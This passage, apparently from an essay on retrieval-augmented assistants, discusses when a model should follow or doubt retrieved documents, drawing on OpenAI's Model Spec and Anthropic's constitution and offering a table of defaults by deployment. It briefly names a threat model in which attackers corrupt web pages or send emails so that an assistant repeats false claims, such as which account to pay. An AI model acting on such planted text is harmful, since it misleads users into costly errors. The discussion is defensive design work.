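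Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. In principle, a model trained to use judgement could apply it to claims as well as commands. But judgement is harder for a developer to predict than a fixed ranking of sources.

### Who may choose the mode

The developer usually knows who can add text to the collection, and the user knows whether they want the contents of a page or the truth about the world. There is good reason to let both influence whether the model defers to retrieved text or doubts it. The text of a retrieved page shouldn't influence that choice, even if it calls the page official. OpenAI divides authority similarly. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it, developers direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users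 direct the model's work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developer.

The developer and the user may want different things. A company might tell its assistant to answer only from company documents, and a customer might then ask whether the answer is true. The developer's instruction takes priority, but the assistant can still say that the answer comes from the company's documents and that it hasn't checked them.

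Users may also find it hard to make a model doubt a page. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* and found that most relied more on claims in documents than on claims by users. That is often reasonable, since users make mistakes too. But it suggests that telling the model a page is wrong may not override the page, so a separate control in the product would be more dependable.

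Permission to follow a document also has limits, because someone who tells an assistant to use the company history means the version they know. The Spec warns, in discussing commands, that an attacker may have corrupted a web page since the user last checked it. The same caution makes sense for facts. A system could record which version the user approved and ask again if the text changes.

### Matching the default to the deployment

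A model has the strongest reason to follow supplied documents when they are private files. It has no memory of last week's contract or a patient's test results, so it has nothing to compare them with. If it doubts them anyway, it can only guess or refuse. New facts raise a milder version of this problem because the model's memory is out of date.

The same default suits anyone who asks what a document says, such as an accountant asking about an invoice. An answer that keeps to a named document is also easier to check than an answer from memory, which comes with no source.

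Skepticism is easier to justify when strangers can add documents and readers rarely open them, as in web search. The attacker can choose a question where a false answer would do a lot of damage. Doubt also does little harm on stable, well-known facts, as Su and colleagues found when they supplied accurate passages.

But people need retrieval most for facts the model's memory can't supply, like a small firm's phone number or yesterday's resignation. If doubt is the default for these, the model has to look for independent confirmation, perhaps using source scores, or decline to answer.

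| Deployment | Who can add text | Suitable default | If page and memory disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a file the user supplies | Whoever wrote the file | Follow | Report the file's claim and note the disagreement separately |
| Company policies with restricted editing | A few employees | Follow | Name the document and its date |
| Web search on stable, well-known facts | Anyone | Doubt | Give the remembered answer and mention the conflicting page |
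| Web search on recent changes | Anyone | Neither | Look for independent confirmation, and attribute the claim |
| Support numbers, payments and medical doses | Often anyone | Doubt | Use a verified source or decline |

A private collection can still contain text from outsiders. For example, anyone who has a person's email address can put text in their inbox. An assistant that answers from the inbox should rely on a message when the owner asks what it says, but doubt the same message when the owner asks which account to pay. Whether the assistant trusts or doubts a document therefore has to depend on the question, even within one conversation.
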